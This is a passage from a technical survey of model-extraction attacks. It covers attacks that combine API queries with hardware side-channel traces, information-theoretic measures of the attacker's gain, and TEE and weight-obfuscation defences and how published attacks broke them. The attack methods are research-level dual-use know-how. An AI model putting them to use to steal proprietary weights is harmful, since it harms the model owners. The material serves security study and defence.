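| | Fully connected network | Shortened MobileNetv1 |
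|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,721,802 | 5,234 |
| Queries | 67 million | About 456,000 |
| Accuracy of the original | 54.3% | 59.7% |
| Accuracy of the copy | 54.0% | 59.2% |
| Fidelity | 93.2% | 88.4% |
| Fooling inputs that transferred to the target | 96.7% | 95.8% |

Both networks are less challenging than they may sound. The shortened MobileNetv1 has about 1/800 as many parameters as the full version, which has about 4.2 million. The fully connected network has 91 per cent of its parameters in the first layer, which has no earlier layers to introduce errors.

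Most of the remaining disagreement came from the last layer. It has no ReLU, so there is no switching to observe, and the researchers had to train it on the labels that the device returned. When they gave the copied MobileNet the original's last layer, fidelity rose from 88.4 to 99.56 per cent. The attack used physical measurements to copy the hidden layers and labels from the API to train the last one.

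All these figures assume that the attacker always reads a neuron's state correctly from a single trace. In the laboratory, a single trace gave the right state 85.9 per cent of the time. Coqueret and colleagues calculate that a majority vote over seven traces would raise this above 99 per cent, and a vote over 13 traces would raise it above 99.9 per cent.

At 13 traces per query, attacking the fully connected network would take about 870 million traces. Even at 99.9 per cent accuracy, tens of thousands of the 67 million readings could be wrong, and a single wrong reading can send the search for a switching point to the wrong place. The researchers accept that the attack needs a success rate close to 100 per cent, but they did not measure how errors affect it. Attacking the shortened MobileNet looks more practical, since it would take about 6 million traces, also at 13 per query, fewer than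 the 20 million that *BarraCUDA* used.

Deeper layers also remain harder to copy. In the MobileNet copy, the largest error in a weight grew from about two millionths in the first layer to 0.05 in the eleventh. Neurons that rarely switch, or that have an input that is almost always zero, take more queries. In the fourth hidden layer of another network, these neurons took about 417,000 queries each on average, compared with 51,000 for ordinary neurons.

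For comparison, the researchers trained a surrogate on the same queries used to attack the MobileNet. It reached a fidelity of only 21.1 per cent, despite having the target's architecture and training settings. But the queries were random patterns, which are poor training data for an image classifier. An attacker who planned to train a surrogate would send pictures, so the gap between 21.1 and 88.4 per cent overstates what the hardware measurements added.

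### Using the API to make measurements useful

API access also helps an attacker who has physical access, because recovering weights from a chip's signals requires known inputs. Mohammadi and colleagues describe even recovering an architecture as starting with recordings made on known inputs, although some architecture-recovery attacks don't need them.

A study can therefore call its attack "physical" and still assume some of the access an API provides. The attacker usually sends inputs to the device, or at least knows them exactly, but does not use the outputs.

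Published attacks assume that the attacker knows the model's exact inputs, but outside the laboratory, physical possession of a device doesn't necessarily provide that knowledge. A digital interface accepts the exact numbers that the attacker sends, but a person who holds a printed picture in front of a security camera knows only what the camera sees, not the value of each pixel, which depends on the lighting, lens and sensor.

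An attacker gains more from choosing the inputs than from only knowing them. In *BarraCUDA*'s 8-bit network, inputs that cancelled three of the four weights in a step could cut the number of candidates for the weights from more than 4 billion to 256.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* found that ordinary pictures work better than random numbers in a network's deep layers, and an ordinary API accepts the kind of data the model was built for.

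API answers can also help an attacker who recovers weights by measurement. With API access, the attacker could compare the copy's answers with the target's to find a faulty class, such as the one with reversed signs in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*. Without this check, the attacker could have nearly correct weights but be unable to tell why the copy performs badly.

Knowing the input is more complicated for language models, because the first layers work on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that stand for tokens. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues assume that the attacker knows these numbers. That is reasonable for a public model such as Llama, whose token embeddings anyone can look up. A proprietary model's embeddings are part of its secret weights. A customer who types a prompt into such a service knows the text but not the numbers that the chip multiplies, so an account alone would not be enough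 for the attack.

When the embeddings are public, an attacker who writes the prompt has a further advantage. Horvath and colleagues point out that the model uses the same weights once for each input token, so a longer prompt makes the chip repeat calculations with a given weight, which puts more information about that weight into a single trace.

### When the second kind of access adds nothing

The clearest evidence of a real gain comes from decision trees, a simpler kind of model. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above 140, and follows the branches to an answer. *TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) attacks trees running inside TEEs on servers. The attacker controls the server's operating system or hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, and can also query the model. Each query returns only the final answer,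 but the hardware leaks the branch taken at each test.

The researchers ran this attack and Tramèr and colleagues' query attack on the same ten trees. They copied all ten with 100 per cent fidelity using the leaked branches, but only one using answers alone. That tree, trained on data about household appliances, took 28,088 queries to copy without the leak and 4,090 with it. On a tree that classified molecules, the two attacks used almost the same number of queries, but fidelity was 84 per cent without the leak and 100 per cent with it.

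The leak helps because many paths through a tree can end in the same answer. If a tree has 100 end points but only two possible labels, the label says little about the path. Without the leak, the number of queries grows roughly as

l² · d · log₂(b/ε)

where l is the number of end points, d the number of input features, b the range of each feature, and ε the precision the attacker wants. With the leak, it grows as

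d · l + l · log₂(b/ε)

For 100 end points, 20 features and a logarithm of 10, the formulas give 2 million and 3,000. The formulas describe growth in difficult cases and are not forecasts. The measured saving on the appliance tree was about sevenfold.

The ten-tree comparison tested the algorithm separately from the hardware. Sander and colleagues also read branches from real Intel and AMD servers, but their Intel method worked only for trees up to eleven levels deep, and six of the ten trees were deeper.

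The advantage shrank when the API returned more information. Query attacks improved considerably when the API added confidence values, and again when it accepted incomplete inputs and reported where in the tree the calculation had stopped. Sander and colleagues concede that an attacker with such an API might prefer to use it if the side channel was expensive. Side-channel leakage and detailed outputs can partly replace each other, so measuring the hardware matters most when the API returns little information.

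The same holds for neural networks. Coqueret and colleagues simulated their combined attack on the 784-128-1 digit network, which the 2020 query attack had copied using only its numerical output. The combined attack recovered the weights more precisely but took 6.4 million queries, more than double the query attack's 3 million. On a network with three small hidden layers, it took about 114,000 queries, compared with 228,000 for the query attack. So when exact numerical outputs were available, adding hardware access reduced the number of queries only for the deeper network.

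With label-only output, the difference is much larger. For the image classifier with 935,370 parameters, the combined attack took about 77 million queries in simulation, while the label-only query attack of 2025 is roughly estimated to need more than 100 billion. Both figures rest on favourable assumptions, including perfect recovery of earlier layers, but the gap is more than a thousandfold, so a large difference would probably remain even if the figures were considerably wrong. The combined attacker also knows which neuron each measurement concerns, whereas the query-only attacker has to sort the observations by neuron afterwards, a step that Chen and colleagues blamed in 2026 for "huge runtime in practice".

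Progress in query attacks can also make hardware measurements unnecessary. Coqueret and colleagues needed leakage partly because earlier query attacks could not get past pooling layers. In *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) have since copied small convolutional networks with average pooling using only labels, without measuring the hardware. Their copies agreed with the targets on every prediction tested, although the attacker still had to know the architecture. The two studies attacked different networks, so their fidelity figures are not directly comparable.

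### Small targets, and the gap for language models

The combined attacks differ widely in the hardware and prior knowledge they require.

| Study | Hardware | Largest target | Practice device | What the attacker knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* | Microcontroller | Digit reader using 8-bit numbers | Required | Software library |
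| Lee and colleagues | Desktop processor shared with the attacker's program | Image classifiers with over 20 million weights | None reported | Software library and some settings of the first layer |
| Coqueret and colleagues, 2026 | Microcontroller | 1.7 million parameters | Not required | Architecture |
| Sander and colleagues | Server processors | Decision tree with 469 nodes | None reported | Range of each input value |

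Lee and colleagues attacked the largest neural networks and relied least on the hardware. They obtained only one useful number from it, the image size, and did the rest with queries. The studies that used physical measurements to recover scores or hidden layers attacked only models small enough to run on a microcontroller. Microcontrollers are also unusually easy to measure because they do one thing at a time.

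Nothing comparable appears to be public for large language models. *Kraken* comes closest. It measured Llama's leakage on a GPU with known inputs, but it only partly identified individual weights and did not use the model's answers. The known method for recovering a commercial language model's last layer works through the API, without hardware measurements.

Other hardware studies of language models focus on stealing people's data. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) recovered users' prompts and generated text from the electromagnetic emissions of devices running language models locally. Hadad and Guri inferred properties of private pictures by monitoring shared hardware, and stress that their attacker needs no access to the model's outputs. Neither attack recovers the model's weights, and an attacker who sends their own prompts would learn nothing new about those exchanges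 from these leaks, because they already know the prompts and the responses.

The neuron-switching method would not transfer easily either. Coqueret and colleagues tested it only on ReLU networks, where every neuron is either on or off. Many language models use smooth functions such as GELU, which have no sharp boundary between on and off. In a busy data centre, the attacker would also have trouble matching traces to prompts. Few researchers have tried to combine the two kinds of access against a language model, so the lack of a published attack is only weak evidence that none is possible.

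## Measuring what the combined adversary gains

Studies of combined attacks report results in different units, such as images that fool the model, percentage points of accuracy, or queries. Information theory measures them all in bits. It also shows when a second kind of access must help and when it cannot.

### Uncertainty in bits

The *entropy* of a secret W is the attacker's uncertainty about it. If the attacker gives each possible value w the probability p(w), then

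H(W) = − Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

If a weight is equally likely to have any of eight values, its entropy is 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the value. If the attacker assigns a probability of 93 per cent to one value and 1 per cent to each of the other seven, the entropy is 0.56 bits.

Let Q be the attacker's record of queries and answers, and S the physical signals. H(W | Q) is the average entropy that remains once the attacker has seen Q. The reduction is the *mutual information* between the secret and the record:

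I(W; Q) = H(W) − H(W | Q)

An attacker who already has Q and then sees S gains the *conditional mutual information*:

I(W; S | Q) = H(W | Q) − H(W | Q, S)

Adding the two lines cancels H(W | Q) and leaves everything the two sources reveal together:

I(W; Q, S) = I(W; Q) + I(W; S | Q)

*Best Information is Most Successful* (de Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues, 2019) uses the same definitions to study side-channel attacks on encryption keys. The last term is never negative, because extra evidence cannot raise entropy on average. A combined adversary therefore learns at least as much as an API-only adversary who sends the same queries. Swapping Q and S gives the same result for the physical-only adversary.

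The words "on average" matter because one misleading trace can leave an attacker less certain than before. An attacker who is 90 per cent sure that a weight is positive has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and a trace that makes the odds even raises this to 1 bit. The uncertainty still falls or stays the same when averaged over all possible traces.

### Three toy cases

Let A, B and R be independent fair coin flips, each carrying one bit of information. A and B are secrets, and R is a random bit of no interest in itself. The *exclusive or* of two bits, written with ⊕ as in A ⊕ R, is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ.

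| Case | Secret | Queries reveal | Signals reveal | Bits from queries alone | Bits from signals alone | Bits signals add to queries | Bits from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bit | A | A | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Different bits | A and B | A | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Scrambled bit | A | R | A ⊕ R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the scrambled case, suppose the signals show a 1. Then either A is 1 and R is 0, or A is 0 and R is 1. Both are equally likely, so an attacker with only the signals learns nothing about A. R alone doesn't help either, because it is unrelated to the secret. An attacker who has both the signals and R can work out A with certainty.

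*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) uses *redundancy* for information that several sources share and *synergy* for information that only a combination of sources provides. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) describes XOR (exclusive or) as a classical example of synergy.

An older measure, *interaction information*, is the information the signals add to the queries minus the information they reveal alone. It is −1 for the same bit, 0 for different bits and +1 for the scrambled bit. But a target with one secret of the "same bit" kind and another of the "scrambled" kind also scores 0, even though it has both redundancy and synergy. Williams and Beer explain that the measure can be negative because it combines redundancy and synergy in one number, and they propose splitting the information into parts that are never negative.

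Attacks on real models resemble all three cases. If an API returns exact numbers, an attacker may be able to solve for the weights from those alone, and signals from the chip then repeat much of the same information. The attack on the shortened MobileNet is closer to the case of different bits, because the attacker learned the hidden layers from the hardware and used the labels to help fit the last layer. Recovering weights from a chip resembles the scrambled bit, because the signal depends on both the weight and the input, and the attacker knows the input from the record of queries.

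Masking, the countermeasure that splits a secret into random-looking parts, also creates a scrambled bit. *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) analyses a chip that handles both a random mask and a secret byte combined with that mask. Both leak from the hardware, so an attacker can combine them without using the outputs. In simulations, the attacker's information still approached the full 8 bits, but this took many more traces than on an unmasked chip.

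### How many traces a secret takes

Bits also set a minimum on the number of traces. Suppose a secret has n bits, all values are equally likely, and each trace reveals at most J bits. De Chérisey and colleagues proved that an attacker who succeeds with probability P after q traces must satisfy

n − (1 − P) log₂(2ⁿ − 1) − H₂(P) ≤ q · J

where H₂(P) is the entropy of an event with probability P. For a blind guess, P is 2⁻ⁿ and the left side is zero. For certain success, the left side is n, so the attacker needs at least n/J traces, whatever method they use to analyse them. The minimum can be close to what an attacker really needs. For a key byte measured with a signal 100,000 times weaker than the noise, the researchers calculated a minimum of 1.3 million traces, while the best possible attack needed about 1.5 million.

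The same reasoning gives a rough figure for GPUs. With bell-curve noise, one measurement carries at most ½ log₂(1 + r) bits, where r is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. The Hamming weight of a random 16-bit number has a variance of 4, and *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* estimated a noise variance of 850², or 722,500, for *BarraCUDA*. One measurement therefore reveals at most about four millionths of a bit, so recovering an unknown 16-bit weight takes at least 4 million traces, about a third of the number in the simulated reconstruction. An attacker can need fewer traces by using several moments in each trace when the chip handles the same weight, as *Kraken* did.

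Each API answer also carries a limited amount of information. A label chosen from ten carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, while ten logits at 64-bit precision could carry up to 640. This is one reason physical measurements add more when the service returns only labels.

### What the formula leaves out

The digit network's hidden neurons can be arranged in about 10²¹⁵ equivalent orders, and queries cannot reveal which one the network uses. A probe that shows the chip computing the neurons one by one could reveal the order. This would give the attacker about 716 bits that no API-only adversary can get, but those bits would not make the stolen copy work any better.

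The formula also leaves out the computation needed to recover the weights from the evidence. A long list of labels may fit only one network, up to such reorderings, and that network may still be too hard to find. In that case the signals add almost no information in theory, but they may determine whether the attack can finish.

The formula also assumes that the attackers send the same queries, but a real combined adversary can choose each query after reading the last trace. Coqueret and colleagues find the point where a neuron switches by repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs, using the trace to decide which half to keep. An API-only adversary who sees only labels would not know which queries to send, so part of the gain from the hardware is a better choice of Q.

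Researchers cannot directly compute the mutual information terms for a full network. *CREDIT* (2026), a study of how owners can recognise stolen models, explains that the inputs and outputs of deep networks generally lack a well-defined distribution. *Marich* (2023), a query attack, instead maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the copy's predictions and the target's. This measure is closer to fidelity than to knowledge of the weights.

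### AIRAVATA's checklist

Duddu and Rao made the problem manageable by using a checklist in place of the model's actual contents. AIRAVATA covers the five groups of attacks in their scheme and six attributes of the target model: number of layers, layer types, parameters per layer, activation function, parameter values and training settings.

The framework is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence the probabilities of others. The top row has the five attacks, each either used or not. Arrows lead from each attack to the attributes it can reveal, and from the attributes to a single grade for the attacker's knowledge. The grade is high if the attacker infers all six attributes, medium for three to five, and low for fewer than three. Duddu and Rao describe these thresholds as subjective.

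Five attacks allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, including no attack. The researchers made one record for each combination, marked the attributes that those attacks reveal according to published work, and assigned the grade by counting. Under this rule, 12 combinations are graded high, 17 medium and three low. A program then estimated the network's probabilities from the 32 records and calculated a degree of belief in each grade.

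These are the combinations with the highest belief in "high" knowledge for each adversary:

| Adversary | Attacks used | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-only | Classifier that guesses the design, plus stealing functionality | 0.0824 | 0.1822 | 0.7354 |
| Physical-only | Memory and cache, plus power | 0.0693 | 0.8142 | 0.1166 |
| Combined | All five | 0.0824 | 0.1822 | 0.7354 |

In AIRAVATA's results, the combined adversary gains nothing over the best API-only attack. Combining memory and cache measurements with functionality stealing gives 0.7354, the same as using all five attacks.

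### Why the two adversaries tie

The API-only adversary's two attacks already cover all six attributes on the list, and six is the highest grade. Physical access could raise the score only by revealing something not on the list.

It could also reveal the same attributes more reliably, as Duddu and Rao say it does, but the records have no field for reliability. Memory and cache attacks have the same four attributes marked "yes" as the classifier that guesses a design from inputs and outputs, so each scores 0.1024 for high knowledge when used alone.

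AIRAVATA also treats a second attack that reveals the same attribute as redundant, like the second copy of the same bit in the toy example. But if two independent attacks each identify the activation function 80 per cent of the time, at least one of them will be right 96 per cent of the time, and an attacker who can check the answer benefits from having both. AIRAVATA records an attribute as inferred only if one of the chosen attacks reveals it by itself, so it cannot represent a case like the scrambled bit.

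The physical-only adversary scores poorly for a different reason. It can't get the training settings, such as the learning rate (which controls how far each training step changes the weights), so it can collect at most five attributes and never scores above "medium". But an attacker who has the full architecture and every weight can run the model without knowing how the owner trained it.

The checklist also gives odd results for some combinations. Power measurements and stealing functionality can both reveal weights, but together they score only 0.1364 for high knowledge because neither reveals layer types. Replacing the power measurements with the classifier, which reveals no weights, raises the score to 0.7354.

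### Where the 0.7354 comes from

The figure is the program's estimate from 32 records, not a success rate measured by attacking a model. In those records, the best API-only combination always leads to a high grade. The estimate is still below 1 because the program smooths it, in effect adding a few imaginary records in which every outcome is equally common.

A standard smoothing rule with the weight of five imaginary records reproduces both 0.7354 and 0.1166. It gives each attribute that an attack can reveal a probability of 34.5/37, or 93.2 per cent. The probability of getting all six is then 0.932⁶, about 66 per cent. Most of the remaining probability of "high" comes from sets of attributes that never occur in the records, where the program assigns the three grades equal probability.

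With one imaginary record instead of five, the API-only score would be about 0.93 and the physical-only score about 0.03, even though the evidence about the attacks would be the same.

Duddu and Rao say they used subjective probabilities because data on extraction attacks are scarce. The structure could be more useful if measured success rates replaced the yes-or-no entries. As published, it mainly shows which attacks reveal the same attributes. For example, timing adds nothing to the classifier, because both reveal the number of layers.

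### Why weights score lowest

AIRAVATA also gives each attribute an *information gain* in bits. The last column, counted from the 32 records, helps to explain the scores.

| Attribute | Information gain (bits) | Combinations that reveal it, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 0.556 | 16 |
| Activation function | 0.372 | 28 |
| Parameters per layer | 0.372 | 28 |
| Type of layers | 0.346 | 24 |
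| Number of layers | 0.251 | 30 |
| Parameter values | 0.227 | 24 |

The figures in the table measure how much knowing that a combination reveals a given attribute helps in guessing whether its grade is low, medium or high. The grade has an entropy of only 1.34 bits, and counting the 32 records reproduces all six gains. Duddu and Rao instead present the figures as showing how much each attribute reduces the entropy of the target model. That would mean a model's weights, which take up over a million bits even in the digit network, contain less information than its learning rate, which would be strange.

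Training settings come first because only one attack reveals them. Twelve of the 16 combinations that include this attack are high, and none of the other 16 are. Parameter values are a poorer guide, since 12 of the 24 combinations that reveal them are high, 11 are medium and one is low.

The ranking therefore depends on how many attacks reveal an attribute, and in which combinations, but not on what the attribute is worth. If someone showed that power measurements could also reveal training settings, the same attacks would reveal both training settings and weights, so each would score 0.383. The score for weights would rise and the score for training settings would fall, although neither had become more or less useful to a thief. An owner who used the published table to decide what to protect would guard training settings, such as the learning rate, before the weights.

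### Fidelity per query and per trace

A better measure would start from what the attacker ends up with and what it costs. Let F(q, t) be the fidelity of the best copy an attacker can make with q queries and t traces, with prior knowledge and test inputs held fixed. F(q, 0) is the black-box baseline, the result from queries alone. The gain from adding physical access is then

G(q, t) = F(q, t) − F(q, 0)

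Unlike AIRAVATA's grade, this quantity reflects gains from more accurate measurements and from sources that work only in combination. It also excludes useless information, such as the order of the neurons. Comparing the combined attack with physical access alone requires a separate baseline, F(0, t), and a statement of how the attacker with only physical access knows the inputs.

Researchers already publish parts of this measure. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues reported the number of queries alongside the largest error in the copy's outputs and weights. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* plots the copy's accuracy against the number of traces. For its smallest network, further traces kept correcting individual weights after accuracy had levelled off, so a count of bits would have kept rising without helping the thief. The paper does not report how often the copy agrees with the original.

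Coqueret and colleagues come closest to measuring what the combined adversary gains, because they report queries and fidelity for the combined attack and separately measure how many traces each reading needs. One of their targets was a two-way classifier with 2,059 parameters, which Chen and colleagues had copied in 2024 using labels alone.

| | Labels alone | Labels and measurements |
|---|---|---|
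| Queries | 5.9 million | 142,000 |
| Fidelity | 100% | 99.5% |
| Traces, if one per query is enough | None | 142,000 |
| Traces, at 13 per query | None | 1.9 million |

Coqueret and colleagues report that their method needs about 41 times fewer queries, but that figure assumes perfect readings. They need 13 traces per query to reach 99.9 per cent accuracy, which reduces the advantage to about three times fewer runs of the model.

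Even 13 traces per reading may be too few, because finding one switching point takes about 40 readings and a single wrong reading can make the point wrong. The researchers calculate that 96.1 per cent of the points would be correct if each reading were 99.9 per cent accurate, compared with 0.2 per cent if the attacker took one trace per reading. A neuron in this network's first layer has 1,024 weights and a bias, so the attacker needs at least 1,025 points to solve for them, and about 40 of those points would be wrong. The attacker would have to take more traces or find a way to discard the wrong points.

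The gain looks more robust for the image classifier with 935,370 parameters. At 13 traces per query, the estimated thousandfold saving in queries becomes about a hundredfold saving in model runs, which leaves much more room for error than a threefold saving.

Results should report queries and traces separately, because the difficulty of obtaining each depends on the setting. An attacker who owns the device may be able to send extra queries at almost no expense, and is limited mainly by the time needed to record traces. On a commercial service, each query costs money and may alert the provider, while a technician beside the server might record traces of other customers' traffic without sending any queries. The same attack could be easy in one setting and impractical in the other, and a single combined score would hide that difference.

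## Secure hardware that tries to leave the attacker only the API

Secure hardware is an attempt to make the gain G(q, t) equal to zero. The owner of a phone controls a model's inputs, sees its outputs and holds the chip that runs it. The designer wants that person to learn no more than a stranger with an account could, so the black-box baseline F(q, 0) becomes the target for the defence:

F(q, t) = F(q, 0) for every t

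Here t covers everything the attacker can observe outside the protected area, including the contents of ordinary memory. The attacker can still attempt every query attack against a design that meets this target, so the owner also needs interface defences.

Leaving the attacker only the API protects a model most when the API returns little. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) assume a model that returns only labels. To see whether this was realistic, they checked 24 popular Android apps that run models on the phone. All 24 showed users a label and kept the scores internal.

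### Why a protected model can run slowly

The simplest way to reach the baseline is to run the whole model inside a TEE. Zhang and colleagues report that this can make the delay up to 50 times the normal one. Large networks normally run on a GPU, which does thousands of multiplications at once. The TEEs they consider are part of a computer's main processor, which has only a handful of cores, so a model running inside one can't use the GPU. Protected memory is also scarce, and moving data in and out of it takes time.

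In a test on a desktop computer with an Intel TEE and a gaming GPU, the image classifier VGG16 processed 103 pictures a second on the GPU and 1.55 in the TEE, so the GPU was 66 times as fast. For two other networks, the GPU was 37 and 76 times as fast. A real-time service needs about 30 pictures a second, and none of the three networks came close to that in the TEE.

### Leaving part of the model outside

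Partitioned designs keep some of the network in the TEE and send the rest to the GPU, where the device's owner can read it. Their designers assumed that the exposed part would reveal little more than the API does.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with an attacker who uses public models. They assume that the owner, like many developers, fine-tuned a public network on private data. The attacker can download the same network, replace some of its weights with the exposed ones, and train the result on the target's answers. The attacker was limited to fewer than one query for every 100 examples in the original training set.

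The researchers chose five published designs and ran the attack on three image classifiers, each trained on four sets of pictures. In their introduction, they report that the copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 4.24 times when the whole model was exposed. For membership inference, the figures were 1.16 to 1.28 times the baseline, compared with 1.36. Their detailed results include two designs that did worse than these ranges:

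| Design | What stays in the TEE | Accuracy of copy, relative to baseline | Accuracy of membership inference, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers; a secret number rescales the others | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 3.91 | 1.25 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92 | 1.28 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03 | 1.34 |
| ShadowNet | The ReLU steps; the other layers go out in disguise | 4.28 | 1.39 |
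| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 | 1.39 |

ShadowNet protected the models no better than leaving them exposed, because the attacker could reverse its obfuscation of 95 per cent of the weights.

These ratios depend heavily on the baseline. On a set of face pictures, the black-box attacker already reached 45 to 49 per cent accuracy, so full exposure only about doubled it. On a task with 100 classes, the baseline was 11 to 15 per cent and full exposure multiplied it by five to seven. More queries would raise the attacker's baseline and shrink all the ratios. The raw figures are stronger evidence than the ratios. For a ResNet18 target trained on a ten-class task, the black-box copy got 20 per cent of pictures right, copies made against the five designs got 88 to 94 per cent, and the unprotected model got 96 per cent.

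An attacker guessing at random would get membership inference right 50 per cent of the time. Against the five designs, the attacker is right 58 to 70 per cent of the time on average, so the designs fail less badly here than they do against copying.

Keeping more of the network inside the TEE helps, but the four designs with an adjustable split had to keep an average of 82 to 95 per cent of the computation there to bring copying down to the baseline. That removes most of the reason for splitting the model. The amount needed was also unpredictable. To protect the AlexNet network, DarkneTZ had to shield all of the computation on one ten-class task but only 39 per cent on another.

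### Separating the private weights before training

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to splitting the network after fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, so private information ends up in every layer and no later split can separate it cleanly.

Their own design, TEESlice, reverses the order by separating the private part of the model from the public part before training. The owner leaves a public network's weights unchanged, adds small layers called slices alongside it, and trains only the slices on the private data. The owner then removes the least important slices for as long as accuracy stays within 1 per cent of the original model's. On the device, the slices run in the TEE, while the GPU does the public network's multiplications using weights that anyone could already have downloaded.

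The numbers passing between the TEE and the GPU could still reveal the slices, so the TEE masks them. For example, to multiply a private value of 5 by a public weight of 3, the TEE adds a random mask of 40 and sends 45 to the GPU. The GPU returns 135, and the TEE subtracts 3 × 40 = 120 to get 15. In the real design, the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, so the masked value looks random to anyone without the mask.

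TEESlice kept about 5 per cent of the computation in the TEE, not counting the non-linear steps, which take little computation. The attacker's copies averaged 1.23 times the baseline accuracy, and membership inference did no better than guessing. In the worst case, the copy reached 31 per cent accuracy against a baseline of 15 per cent, although the attacker would have had 93 per cent if the model had been unprotected. When the researchers let the attacker send up to 30,000 queries, they found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and a fully shielded model.

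The protected networks processed 41 to 86 images per second, which is fast enough for real-time use but slower than the 103 to 495 images per second that the same networks processed without protection. The owner also has to retrain the model and needs a good enough public network to build on.

Other designers have kept the usual order and tried to choose the exposed weights more carefully. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each block of weights would help a thief, then shields the most useful ones until a simulated attack comes within about one percentage point of the baseline. It reports almost the same protection as shielding everything, at about six times the speed on average and up to 25 times. But the weights outside the TEE have still been through private training, so the result depends on how closely the simulated attack resembles a real one.

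### When the TEE reuses its masks

In the example above, the TEE has to subtract 120, and calculating that number takes as much work as doing the original multiplication inside the TEE. TEESlice computes these corrections in advance. This is safe if the TEE uses each mask only once, but a language model then needs an enormous number of masks.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) examines the shortcut designers take, which is to store a small, fixed set of masks and their corrections in the TEE. To make a new mask, the TEE adds the stored masks together in random proportions. Adding the stored corrections in the same proportions gives the correction for the new mask, with almost no computation.

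Masks made by combining a few stored masks are much less random than they look. For example, in three-dimensional space, all combinations of two stored masks lie on one plane, so any part of the data perpendicular to that plane reaches the GPU unhidden. A language model's internal data have thousands of dimensions, and the stored masks cover only a few of them. An attacker who sees enough masked messages can identify those few dimensions and ignore them.

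Saini and colleagues tried this on a system modelled on TransLinkGuard, which hides a model by shuffling its weights into a secret order. The attacker controlled the device's software and GPU but could not look inside the TEE. Recovering the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B took about six minutes, so all 32 layers would take a little over three hours at that rate. The attack also worked at the scale of a model with 405 billion parameters. Unlike the attack by Zhang and colleagues, it does not need a public version of the model.

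The same shortcut weakens protection against tampering. SOTER and another design, TSQP, insert test inputs with known answers into the GPU's work to catch an owner who alters the results. SOTER makes all its tests from ten stored ones. An attacker who can tell the tests from the real inputs can return correct results for the tests and falsify the rest.

### Disguised weights in language models

Several designs for language models disguise all the large weight matrices before sending them to the GPU. Undoing the disguise must take the TEE less computation than doing the multiplication itself, or there is no point in using the GPU. The obvious disguises that meet this requirement are reordering a matrix's columns or multiplying each column by a secret number.

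Neither one changes a column's direction. Doubling the column (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which points the same way. Fine-tuning tends to leave directions nearly unchanged too, so an attacker with the public starting model can match each disguised column to its original. *Game of Arrows* (2025) demonstrated this weakness in five designs and proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak. For each column wᵢ, ArrowCloak releases

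pᵢ · wᵢ + qᵢ · v

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers and v is a secret column that all the others share. It then shuffles the results. The addition turns each column in a new direction, and the matching attack fell back almost to the baseline.

ArrowCloak lasted about a year before Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke it in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. Every released column contains some multiple of the same v, so the columns together reveal it. Their attacker had the disguised weights and the public starting model but sent no queries and had no training data. In six tests, the attack matched at least 99.92 per cent of the columns correctly. The rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.39 to 99.54 per cent of test inputs.

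The break also undid the theoretical argument by ArrowCloak's designers that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem that underlies many modern encryption schemes. To establish that, they would have had to prove that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Instead, they rewrote ArrowCloak in the notation of Learning with Errors, which doesn't prove that breaking it is as hard, because an easy problem can also be written in that notation.

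More secret columns make the disguise stronger. On a version of the language model BERT that classifies reviews as positive or negative, the copy agreed with the original 95.53 per cent of the time with 64 secret columns and 48.05 per cent with 512, which is about what guessing would give. But BERT's square matrices are only 768 columns wide, so correcting for 512 secret columns takes about a third more multiplications than computing such a layer from scratch. At that strength, using the GPU saves the TEE no work.

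A month later, in September, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that the weakness extends well beyond ArrowCloak. They found that seven published disguises use only four operations: reordering columns, rescaling them, changing a few scattered entries, and adding a pattern built from a few secret columns. They built one attack for all four. Their attacker sees the disguised weights, has the public starting model, and can collect answers for a set of examples up to 1 per cent the size of the owner's training set.

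They tested five of the published disguises, including ArrowCloak, and a sixth that combined all four operations. The target models were small, and the largest was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The copies averaged about 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.5 per cent for an attacker who ignored the disguised weights and 91.1 per cent for one who had the real weights.

Some of these designs periodically change the secrets they use to disguise the weights. Frequent changes can weaken the protection, because each one gives the attacker another view of the same weights, and comparing the views helps to remove the disguise.

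Zhou and colleagues also proposed a stronger scheme, which mixes columns with one another and rows with one another. Against their attack, it brought the copies back to 1.00 times the baseline on average, with a range from 0.78 to 1.31 across nine combinations of model and task. That average slightly overstates the protection, because an attacker who does worse with the disguised weights than without them can ignore them. Counting every result below 1 as 1 raises the average to about 1.06.

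A bigger concern is that they tested the scheme against only one attack, which they had built for the older disguises and did not adapt to the new disguise. They acknowledge this and do not claim that the scheme is secure in general. ArrowCloak had also passed a test against the attack its designers knew about.

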